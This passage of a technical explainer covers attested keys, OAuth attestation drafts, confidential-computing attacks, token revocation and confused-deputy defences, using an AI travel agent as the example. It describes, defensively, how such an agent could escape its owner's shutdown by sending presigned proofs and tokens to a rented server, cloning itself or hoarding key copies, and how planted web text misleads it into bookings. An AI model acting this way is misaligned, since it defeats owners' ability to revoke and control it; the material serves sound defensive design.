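*OAuth 2.0 Attestation-Based Client Authentication* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) is the standard closest to completion. It is a working-group draft designed largely for phone apps. By version 12, dated 13 October 2026, the OAuth group had reached consensus on the draft, which was waiting for the write-up that precedes wider IETF review.

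The draft follows the passport model, but its terms are easy to confuse with those of RFC 9334. Its "client attester" is what RFC 9334 calls a verifier, and is usually the backend of the company that makes the app.

1. The client creates a key pair and gathers any evidence that the backend requires.
2. It sends the evidence and the public key to the backend.
3. The backend checks the evidence and that the client controls the private key. It then signs a statement, called the client attestation, that contains the client's name, an expiry date and the public key.
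4. The backend returns the attestation to the client.
5. The client gets a challenge from the authorization server, if the server uses them.
6. The client signs a proof with its key.
7. The client sends the attestation and the proof to the authorization server, which checks both.

An attestation that passes these checks doesn't necessarily show that the key is in hardware. The draft lets the backend choose the evidence, and the attestation doesn't have to include claims about how the key is stored. The draft also allows a client without a backend to do the backend's work itself. Looker and colleagues therefore advise servers to rely on an attestation only as far as they trust whoever signed it.

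Requiring client attestations would make it harder to get a token by posing as an approved program. In the EvilTokens phishing attacks, for example, the attacker's program was the OAuth client. If Microsoft had required them, that program would have needed an attestation from a backend that Microsoft trusted.

The draft also lets a client tie its DPoP key to the evidence. In the draft's "combined mode", one DPoP proof identifies the client and binds the token, and its key must match the key in the attestation. In the ordinary mode, the client sends two proofs, and the keys don't have to match. An agent could then identify itself with an attested hardware key but have its access token bound to a software key, which recreates the gap described above. For attestation to protect its access tokens, a server should require the combined mode or compare the keys itself.

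The choice of mode could matter a great deal after an agent is shut down. Looker and colleagues require the authorization server to bind refresh tokens to the attested client, normally through the key in its attestation. Suppose the authorization server uses the ordinary mode without challenges, access tokens last five minutes and the refresh token lasts eight hours. Before its owner switched it off, the agent could sign 96 identification proofs with future dates and send them to a rented server, along with the refresh token and the attestation. The rented server could then use one proof every five minutes for eight hours, each time getting an access token for its own key. Challenges would prevent this, as nonces do for DPoP proofs. The combined mode would also prevent it, because every new access token would be bound to the agent's hardware key.

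### Releasing a key only to approved software

In the exchanges so far, the agent's machine creates a key and then proves where the key is held. A key store can instead keep the key and release it only to a machine that proves it is running approved software. *Remote Attestation for Trustworthy Workload Identity* (Novak, Deshpande and Birkholz, 2025) describes both methods for programs in confidential virtual machines. The processor in such a machine encrypts the memory so that the cloud company running the host computer can't read it. It also issues signed reports about the software that started inside the virtual machine.

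Key release makes updates and replacements easier. If the travel agent's cloud machine fails, its replacement can start the same software, send its report to the key store and receive the same key, so the airline doesn't have to register a new one. A program's hash changes with every update, and most companies write their access rules in business terms. Novak and colleagues therefore also suggest translating measurements into stable descriptions such as "Payroll Application" or "Located in Germany".

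The drawback of key release is that the key leaves the store and becomes a software key in the machine's memory, protected from the host but not from programs inside the machine. If the approved software lets the agent read that memory, the agent can copy the key out, and the attestation report will still be correct. Key release therefore protects against an agent only if the approved software keeps the key in a signer that the agent can't control.

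A verifier can also be misled about whether a key was made inside a confidential virtual machine, because the software inside fills in the report field normally used to identify the key. An agent that controls this software could enter the rented server's public key. The verifier therefore has to know that the approved software enters only keys it made and protects. A TPM's key statement is safer in this respect because it also covers the settings that show whether the TPM created the key and can release it.

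Novak and colleagues' proposal was an individual draft from November 2025, and such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them.

### Assurance levels and proposals for agents

A service that accepts many kinds of hardware needs a simple way to compare them. Ganesan reduces the attestation evidence to four levels in the Agent Authenticator, a proposed signer for AI agents.

| Level | Where the key is | What protects the agent's software |
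|---|---|---|
| AL3 | A trusted execution environment, such as a confidential virtual machine | The environment isolates the agent's code, and the evidence includes a measurement of the runtime |
| AL2 | Dedicated secure hardware, such as a TPM | Nothing isolates it from the rest of the machine |
| AL1 | A key store without hardware isolation, or only a cloud company's identity for the program | No hardware isolation |
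| AL0 | Software | Nothing |

A package registry could require AL2 and a person's approval before an agent publishes new code. If one agent passes work to another, the second agent's permissions must require at least the same level as the first's.

Four levels can't capture every difference that matters. A virtual TPM and a separate chip might both count as AL2, although an administrator can clone some virtual TPMs along with their keys. An ordinary Android hardware key, which has hardware isolation but no dedicated chip, doesn't obviously fit any level. A service that relied on the level alone would have to trust the verifier to make these distinctions.

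Ganesan also compares the design with several IETF drafts from 2026.

| Proposal | What it does | Status by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AIMS | Treats agents as workloads, without binding their keys to devices | Working-group draft |
| PTV (Prove-Transform-Verify) | Ties an agent's identity to TPM evidence about its model and policy | Second version of an individual draft |
| AAuth | Has each agent sign every request with its own key, with optional platform attestation | Twelfth version of an individual draft |
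| Condition-bounded credentials | Makes hardware keys usable only under stated conditions | Second version of an individual draft |
| Agent Authenticator | Reports the level at which an agent's key is protected | Research design without a full implementation |

None of these is a finished standard. An owner who wants attested keys today has to use an existing platform's method or build on a draft that may still change.

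### A measurement doesn't predict what a model will do

A program's evidence could include a hash of the AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The airline could then check that the travel agent runs an approved model. But a hash only identifies the model, so someone has to test the model separately to learn how it behaves. Even good tests can't cover every text it might read.

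Suppose the agent's evidence is correct at noon. At 12:01 the agent opens a hotel page with planted instructions, and at 12:02 it follows them and books the wrong room. The weights and the program haven't changed, so new evidence at 12:02 would contain the same measurements. Measuring the owner's instructions wouldn't help either, because the planted text arrived later.

Agents also write and run new programs as they work. A verifier can compare a program's hash with a list of approved hashes, but the list will not include the hash of a script that the agent wrote a minute ago.

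This makes attestation more useful for a signer outside the agent's control than for the agent itself. Someone can review a small signer and publish its hash, and the signer then applies the same rules whatever text the model reads. If the evidence also covered those rules, the airline could check that a $300 limit on bookings was in force, but not whether the traveller wanted a particular $290 booking.

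### Evidence describes the past

Boot measurements describe the software as it was when it started. If an attacker takes over a running program at 3 p.m., the measurements from that morning remain correct, and even a new signature over them at 4 p.m. won't reveal the attack. To detect it, something on the machine would have to measure the running program in a way the attacker can't interfere with.

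A stored result also gets old. The draft by Looker and colleagues lets a client reuse one attestation for many requests, with a fresh proof each time. The proof shows that the client can use its key now, but the backend's check may be weeks old. The draft's sample attestation expires about 24 years after it was issued. The sample only illustrates the format, but it shows that the draft sets no maximum lifetime. A server can enforce its own limit by returning the error "use_fresh_attestation" when an attestation is too old.

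Shorter attestation lifetimes mean more work for the verifier and make an agent more likely to stop working when the verifier is down. For the travel agent, a new attestation each day might be reasonable, with another before an unusually expensive booking.

### Relaying evidence from a genuine machine

An attacker's machine can sometimes pass off another machine's evidence as its own. It forwards the verifier's nonce to a genuine machine and returns the fresh evidence it receives. The signature and nonce are both correct, but the evidence describes the genuine machine rather than the attacker's.

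Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found this problem in systems that exchange evidence during the TLS handshake, where a client usually wants proof that a server runs approved software in a confidential environment. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented relaying. A client could check a legitimate server's evidence and then send its encrypted data to a malicious server. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

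Sardar (2026) traces the problem to tying evidence to a server that hasn't yet proved its identity. In their mailing-list thread, *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, the researchers report using ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on a model of a protocol. They found that relaying works unless an "exporter" ties the evidence to the connection. An exporter is a value that both ends compute from their connection's secrets, so a connection to another machine gives a different value.

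The problem seems to affect more than one product. *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful* (2026), a draft posted with the IETF, argues that evidence exchanged during the handshake may never be enough by itself to protect the data that follows. Its September version counts 14 published vulnerability entries, three of them rated critical, although more than one entry can describe the same flaw. The draft says that evidence exchanged after the handshake may prevent relaying.

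Two papers from autumn 2026 propose other defences. In *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, the client holds back its last handshake message and all its data until it has checked evidence about the server's key material for that session. *PRA-TLS* covers the reverse case, in which the client must prove what it is running. Two protected components on the client's machine derive the same secret from that machine's hardware. One component encrypts the server's nonce with the secret, and the other must decrypt the nonce. If an attacker forwards the request to another genuine machine, the secrets differ and the decryption fails.

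OAuth has a simpler defence against relayed evidence if the evidence identifies a hardware key and every request must be signed with that key. A rented server that relays the travel agent's evidence gets a token, but it needs a signature from the agent's machine each time it uses the token. The agent can still provide those signatures. The evidence would then be accurate, since the key is in the owner's TPM and the approved program is running, even though the requests come from the rented server.

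### Attacks on confidential computing

Attestation also depends on the hardware keeping its own signing keys secret and reporting measurements correctly. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke these protections on servers with Intel and AMD processors.

Some of the attacks need physical access to the server, so that the attacker can place a small circuit board between its processor and its memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, both work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory address to the same result.

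Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines that had passed Intel's own checks as fully up to date. An attacker with such a key can sign a report for any software on any computer, including one without protected memory. They also extracted the signing keys of a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD processor. Those keys used ECDSA, the family of signature methods that includes ES256, so a DPoP key in such a machine might be at risk too.

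In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) brought the cost of parts down to $159. An attacker who already controls the server's software needs one short visit to install the device, which drops some memory writes. On Intel machines, the researchers could give a backdoored virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one. The effect on AMD machines is more limited, and no simple software update can fix the flaw, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*.

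Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks as outside what their products protect against. Intel repeated this position in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) adds that the company plans no fix.

Other attacks work through software alone, for someone who controls the host computer. They all concern AMD's system for confidential virtual machines.

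- StackWarp lets the host run its own code inside a protected machine. It affects five generations of processors, and AMD had issued most of the fixes by the time of The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
- Fabricked lets the host forge reports, or switch on a debugging mode after a machine has passed attestation and then read its memory. It worked every time in tests, and AMD has published firmware updates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*.
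- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which one older processor generation derives its attestation keys. An attacker could then forge reports for any firmware version, including versions meant to fix earlier flaws.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another way for the host to read and change protected memory or forge reports.
- *SKYFALL* lets privileged software on the host read data from protected machines.

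How much this matters depends on who controls the server. An agent inside a virtual machine can't install a circuit board and normally doesn't control the host. An agent that administers its owner's physical servers might have enough control for some of the software attacks. The greater danger to the airline is an outsider who owns a suitable server. With one extracted Intel key, the outsider could claim that any computer was a protected machine running the approved travel agent, and the airline might rate it AL3.

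Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a server is in a secure data centre, or accept only processors they have listed individually. *TEE Anchor* proposes having an organization vouch for the machines it holds. These checks make sense after the recent attacks, but they require trusting whoever runs the building, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

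### The privacy objection

Detailed evidence can identify a device. If the traveller's laptop signed statements for the airline, a hotel and a newspaper with the same attestation key, the three could compare records and tell that the statements came from the same computer. Evidence about installed software can also distinguish a device from others.

DBSC, Chrome's system for binding website logins to a device, sends no attestation. Ackerman and colleagues explain that the website receives only the session's public key, so that the system can't be used to track people. The lack of attestation makes registration less secure. W3C states that DBSC isn't designed to give websites any guarantee about the device or its condition, so a website can't detect malware that registers a software key.

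Google is working on a compromise for companies that would let a website bind a session to a key it already trusts, such as one from a company's certificate, instead of a new key. The company could check the device once, when it issues the certificate, so Chrome wouldn't need to send evidence at each login.

Supporters of attestation reply that the service doesn't need to see the evidence. The verifier can examine it and tell the airline only that the key meets AL2. RFC 9334 allows this, since a verifier's results can leave out manufacturer-specific details.

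Reporting a level in the attestation result doesn't prevent tracking if the result also contains a key or a precise time. Looker and colleagues recommend a different key and attestation for each server. They also advise rounding the times, because matching timestamps could otherwise link attestations issued in the same second. Their design keeps the backend from learning which servers the client contacts, though the backend still sees the evidence.

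Ganesan accepts that levels solve only part of the problem and leaves stronger methods to future work. One candidate is Direct Anonymous Attestation, in which a device proves it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one. An IETF draft listed in *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* applies this method to the roles defined in RFC 9334.

Hiding the details can also weaken security. After an attack like TEE.fail, a service might need to reject one generation of processors or accept only known machines. If it receives only a rating such as "AL3", it has to wait for the verifier to lower that rating. Anonymous attestation makes it even harder to admit only the owner's device, the check needed to keep an agent from registering a key in someone else's TPM.

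The objection is strongest for people's own laptops and phones, because evidence about the device is also evidence about its owner. It is much weaker for an agent on a company's server, which usually has to identify itself to the service anyway. An agent that books travel from a personal laptop falls in between, because the airline already knows the traveller's name but doesn't need a way to recognise the laptop on other websites.

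## What can the owner revoke, and what do the signatures prove?

An owner who destroys a non-exportable key makes every token bound to it useless, including any copies. Tokens bound to the agent's other keys keep working until they expire or the authorization server revokes them. A valid signature proves that the sender could use the key, but not that anyone asked for the action.

### What binding adds to revocation

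The owner of a bearer token can't know how many copies exist. Revoking the token at the authorization server cancels every copy, because all the copies are the same string. This only works at services that check with that server, and other services accept the copies until the token expires.

Binding lets the owner stop a token without help from any server. If the travel agent's key is in a TPM and the owner destroys the key, nobody can sign new requests with it. The owner doesn't need to know which tokens depend on the key or where their copies are.

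Deleting a TPM key's file may not destroy the key, because the TPM usually leaves the key on disk in encrypted form, and the agent could keep a second copy and load it later. The owner has to clear the TPM or keep the machine switched off. A key in a cloud key service is easier to revoke, because the owner can disable it there without touching the agent's machine. If the agent has its own credentials at the authorization server, the owner must disable those too, because its refresh token isn't bound to the DPoP key.

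### Asking the authorization server to revoke

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the usual request for revoking a token. The client sends the token to the authorization server, along with its own credentials if it has any. The server checks that the token belongs to that client, then cancels it. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens.

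A success reply to a revocation request doesn't always mean that access has ended. When asked to revoke an access token, the login server AuthHero returns the success code 200 but does nothing, because it doesn't store those tokens. Lodderstedt and colleagues defined an error message for servers that can't revoke a type of token, but AuthHero returns success instead, so an owner who relies on the reply could wrongly believe that the token no longer works.

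The request also has to contain the token, so an owner can't use it to revoke a token they have never seen, such as one the agent got that is bound to a rented server's key. The owner then needs to revoke access by account. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), an individual draft, proposes a single request that revokes all of a user's existing tokens and makes the user log in again before the server issues new ones. This would cover tokens the owner has never seen, but would also disconnect the user's other applications.

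### How long a revoked token keeps working

Suppose access tokens last five minutes and the owner revokes the travel agent's refresh token at noon. If the access token is self-contained, the airline's API checks its signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so a token issued just before noon works until almost 12:05. The average delay is two and a half minutes if the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the token's life. If the agent can sign five requests a second, it could make up to 1,500 requests after the revocation.

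The API can instead check the token with the authorization server on every call, using the method defined in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015). If the server also cancelled the access token at noon, the next request fails, though the cancellation may take a short time to reach all of the server's machines.

These checks add a network round trip to every call. The API can reduce the load by caching each answer for a while, but a token revoked during that time keeps working until the cached answer expires. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn caching off.

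Shared Signals, a set of standards from the OpenID Foundation, lets one system notify another about events such as a revoked login. In Ganesan's Agent Authenticator, the signer would subscribe to these messages and destroy the agent's keys when a company's login server revoked the agent's access. How soon the keys were destroyed would depend on how quickly the message arrived, and an offline signer would keep them until it reconnected.

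The table assumes that the agent uses DPoP, that nonces last 60 seconds and that the API doesn't cache answers.

| What the owner does at noon | Self-contained five-minute token | Token checked on every call | Tokens bound to other keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revokes the refresh token | Works until 12:05 at the latest | Fails at the next request if the server also cancels access tokens, otherwise by 12:05 | Keep working, unless the server cancels everything issued under the same approval |
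| Destroys the key | Fails by 12:01 | Fails by 12:01 | Keep working |
| Sends a signal that makes the signer destroy the key | Fails within a minute of the signer acting | Fails within a minute of the signer acting | Keep working |
| Revokes all of the user's tokens | Works until 12:05 at the latest | Fails at the next request | Fail with the same delays |

With mutual TLS, destroying the key doesn't close connections that are already open, so a self-contained token could still work until 12:05.

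An owner who suspects the agent should therefore destroy the key first, because that is quick, and then revoke everything on the account in case the agent has tokens bound to other keys. Neither step undoes a booking the airline has already accepted.

### Counters that reveal a copied key

An owner has to notice a problem before revoking anything. A counter can sometimes reveal that two machines have the same key, and WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, includes one as an option. The device raises the number each time it signs and includes it in the signed data, and the website stores the latest value. If a new number isn't higher than the stored one, two copies of the private key may be in use, according to a rule quoted by Shibboleth, an open-source login project.

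Suppose someone clones the travel agent's virtual machine, including its virtual TPM and counter, when the counter is at 40. The clone signs first with the number 41, and the airline accepts it. When the original also sends 41, the airline detects the repeat but can't tell which machine is the original, so it has to block the key for both. Ganesan's design includes a counter of this kind, and a number that fails to rise triggers revocation.

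The counter doesn't help if only one copy stays in use. If an agent moved to a clone before the owner switched off the original, it would escape detection because the numbers would keep rising normally. A counter also can't detect an agent that signs for another machine, because there is still only one key and one count. It can raise false alarms too, if two genuine signatures made at almost the same moment arrive in the wrong order.

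These counters have been of little use to websites. Many devices leave them at zero, which the standard allows, and ImperialViolet's blog post *Signature counters* (2023) advises websites to ignore them. DPoP has no such counter.

### The confused deputy

A booking carries the same valid signature whether the traveller asked for it, planted text caused it or the agent decided on it alone.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its access. The term comes from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, whose example Gallo (2026) retells in *Proof-of-Continuity*. A compiler had permission to write statistics into a protected directory that also contained the billing records. A user who had no permission to change the billing file gave its name as the place to put debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

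AI agents are especially exposed to this problem because they often hold several kinds of access at once and act on text that strangers wrote.

### Gallo's argument

Gallo argues that binding a token to a key limits who may present it, but doesn't show whether a particular use continues the request that justified it. The argument describes each action by its operation *o*, the resource *r* it affects, and its history *ℓ*, the chain of steps that led to it. If an authorization rule *A* ignores the history, it has to give the same answer whenever the operation and resource are the same:

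```
A(o, r, ℓ1) = A(o, r, ℓ2)
```

Such a rule can't accept a booking the traveller asked for and refuse an identical one prompted by text on a web page. Adding a key doesn't help, because the same agent holds the same key in both cases.

Gallo concludes that no system can combine three properties: its decisions ignore history, its agents hold access unrelated to the current request, and it is safe from the confused deputy. Gallo would give up the first. Under the proposed rule, each request starts with a set of permissions, *C*₀. Every later step must prove that it continues the step before, and it can keep or drop permissions but not add any:

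```
C0 ⊇ C1 ⊇ C2 ⊇ ... ⊇ Cn
```

A permission that is missing at the start can therefore never appear later.

The mathematics is correct but simple, since the conclusion follows almost directly from the rule. In *Beyond Proof of Possession*, Gallo (2026) extends the rule to cover which programs may carry out each step, and acknowledges that the main result about shrinking permissions is nearly true by definition. The practical question is whether a real system can meet the rule's assumptions.

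### The argument tested on the travel agent

Suppose the travel agent has one token that allows it to read itineraries and create bookings, and the token is bound to a key in a TPM. In the morning, the traveller asks the agent to book a flight, so *C*₀ contains both permissions. In the afternoon, the traveller asks only for a summary of the itinerary, so *C*₀ contains only the permission to read.

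| What the agent does | Ordinary DPoP check | Gallo's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Books the requested flight in the morning | Accepts | Accepts |
| Books a flight in the afternoon because planted text told it to | Accepts | Refuses, because the afternoon's request didn't include booking |
| Books the wrong flight in the morning because planted text told it to | Accepts | Accepts, because the morning's request included booking |
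| Presents the afternoon booking as a new task of its own | Accepts | Accepts, if the agent can start a new history with its own permissions |

The second row supports Gallo's argument. The morning and afternoon bookings both pass the DPoP check, and only a rule based on the request behind them can tell them apart.

As the third row shows, the rule stops planted text from adding a permission, but the text can still mislead an agent into misusing one that the task needs.

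The last row depends on two assumptions that Gallo sets out: every route to the airline's data goes through the check (complete mediation), and the system assigns every action to the request that caused it (causal attribution). Gallo also assumes that nobody can forge the evidence linking one step to the next.

Causal attribution is the hardest to achieve. Suppose the agent saves the web page's planted text in its notes, and a scheduled job later reads the notes and books a flight. The booking looks like part of the scheduled job, although the web page caused it. Gallo acknowledges that memory, queues and timers can all break the causal link in this way, and that the theory can miss the case of Hardy's compiler for the same reason. The theory also assigns each action to only one history. An AI model's output can depend on everything it has read, so an action may have several causes and may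 be hard to trace to one request.

Gallo describes an early open-source implementation, PIC-X, that lacks much of this. The September 2026 version doesn't tie a step to the request it continues or check for revocation. An approved program that gets hold of the resulting token can continue the chain even if nobody gave it the token. PIC-X therefore isn't yet evidence that the full rule works in practice.

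### Separate tokens for each task

The best reply to Gallo is to give the agent less access that it could misuse. If the agent running in the afternoon has only a token for reading itineraries, an ordinary permission check will refuse the booking without using the agent's history.

*Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026) works through a similar plan for a trip from Los Angeles to Paris. The user gives a coordinating agent a budget of $5,000. The coordinator gives a flight agent a token with a $1,500 limit that lets it search for and hold seats, but not pay for them. After the user approves the whole plan, the coordinator revokes the tokens for holding seats and rooms and issues new ones for paying specific amounts. If the user revokes the coordinator's token, a booking service that checks the chain will refuse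 the other agents too.

This plan gives up the second of Gallo's three properties, since each agent holds only what its task needs. Gallo considers that impractical because services usually need some access of their own. The objection is fair for a company's payment system but weaker for an agent that someone starts for one trip. The two approaches are also closer than they first appear, because Gallo accepts that a system already takes history into account if its tokens carry a request's context and its servers check it.

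For the travel agent, separate tokens are the better choice today because they need fewer new mechanisms, though the airline has to offer narrow enough permissions. They work less well for an agent that runs for months and handles a person's mail, calendar and travel together, because the agent can use the morning's booking token in the afternoon if it still has it. Something outside the agent, such as a separate signer, then has to control which token each task may use. This raises Gallo's problem of working out which task a request belongs to.

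The benefit of separate tokens also depends on being able to revoke them quickly. Subramanian and Sengupta point out that revoking a token is extremely hard or even impossible if a service checks it entirely offline. They think the extra delay of an online check is acceptable in most cases.

### What records can show afterwards

Suppose the traveller finds an unwanted $290 booking a week later. If the airline kept the DPoP proof, it can show that someone with access to the agent's key signed a request to create a booking, but it can't show which flight or price they requested. With mutual TLS, the airline can't show that anyone signed a booking request.

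The agent's own log may also show what it read and why it chose the flight. But *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) warns that an agent under an attacker's control can leave out, change or invent entries, and that the company running the agent can rewrite the log too. The log is useful for finding mistakes, but it is weak evidence in a dispute about whether the agent misbehaved.

A log kept by a separate signer is stronger. In Ganesan's design, the signer records every action it approves or refuses, along with the agent, the target and the permission it relied on. It signs each record with a key that the agent can't use and includes a hash of the previous record. If someone deletes record 57, the hash in record 58 won't match any record. Each service also receives the latest hash with every signed statement, so the owner can check the log against the hashes held by those services. An administrator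 could still stop the signer, but regular signed messages would make the gap visible. The log would show whether the agent asked for the $290 booking, but not whether planted text was the reason. It also wouldn't include anything the agent did with a token it got elsewhere.

Figuera proposes a system called Sello, in which the service receiving a request provides the evidence. A booking would leave a receipt as follows.

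1. The agent sends the airline a token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer has signed the token, so the agent can't substitute another key.
2. The airline handles the request and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and reply.
3. The airline encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log that nobody can change unnoticed.
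4. The owner later finds the receipt using a hash of the token, checks the airline's signature and decrypts it.

An agent can't forge this receipt without the airline's signing key. If the owner has a copy of the booking request, they can hash it to check whether it is the request the airline says it received. The owner can also compare the receipts with the agent's log to look for actions the agent left out.

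The cryptography takes little time. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one about 0.28 milliseconds, excluding the time needed to send receipts to a public log.

A service that doesn't issue receipts leaves no trace, and one that works with the attacker can issue false ones. The log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass the checks. If an agent's access token changes every five minutes, covering a full day would take 288 searches by token. To find receipts for a token the agent got in secret, the owner would have to go through the whole log. The largest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

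Records are also easier to interpret if the token names both the person and the agent. An OAuth token can do this with an "act" claim, short for actor:

```
"sub": "customer-40817",
"act": { "sub": "travel-agent-7" }
```

The airline can then separate the agent's bookings from those the traveller made personally. Many organisations can't do this yet. Otsuka and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. Otsuka and colleagues also found no deployed standard for checking longer chains, in which one agent passes work to another.

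Naming both parties shows whose access the agent used, but not that the traveller wanted the $290 flight. The airline would need the traveller's signed approval of that booking as evidence of that.
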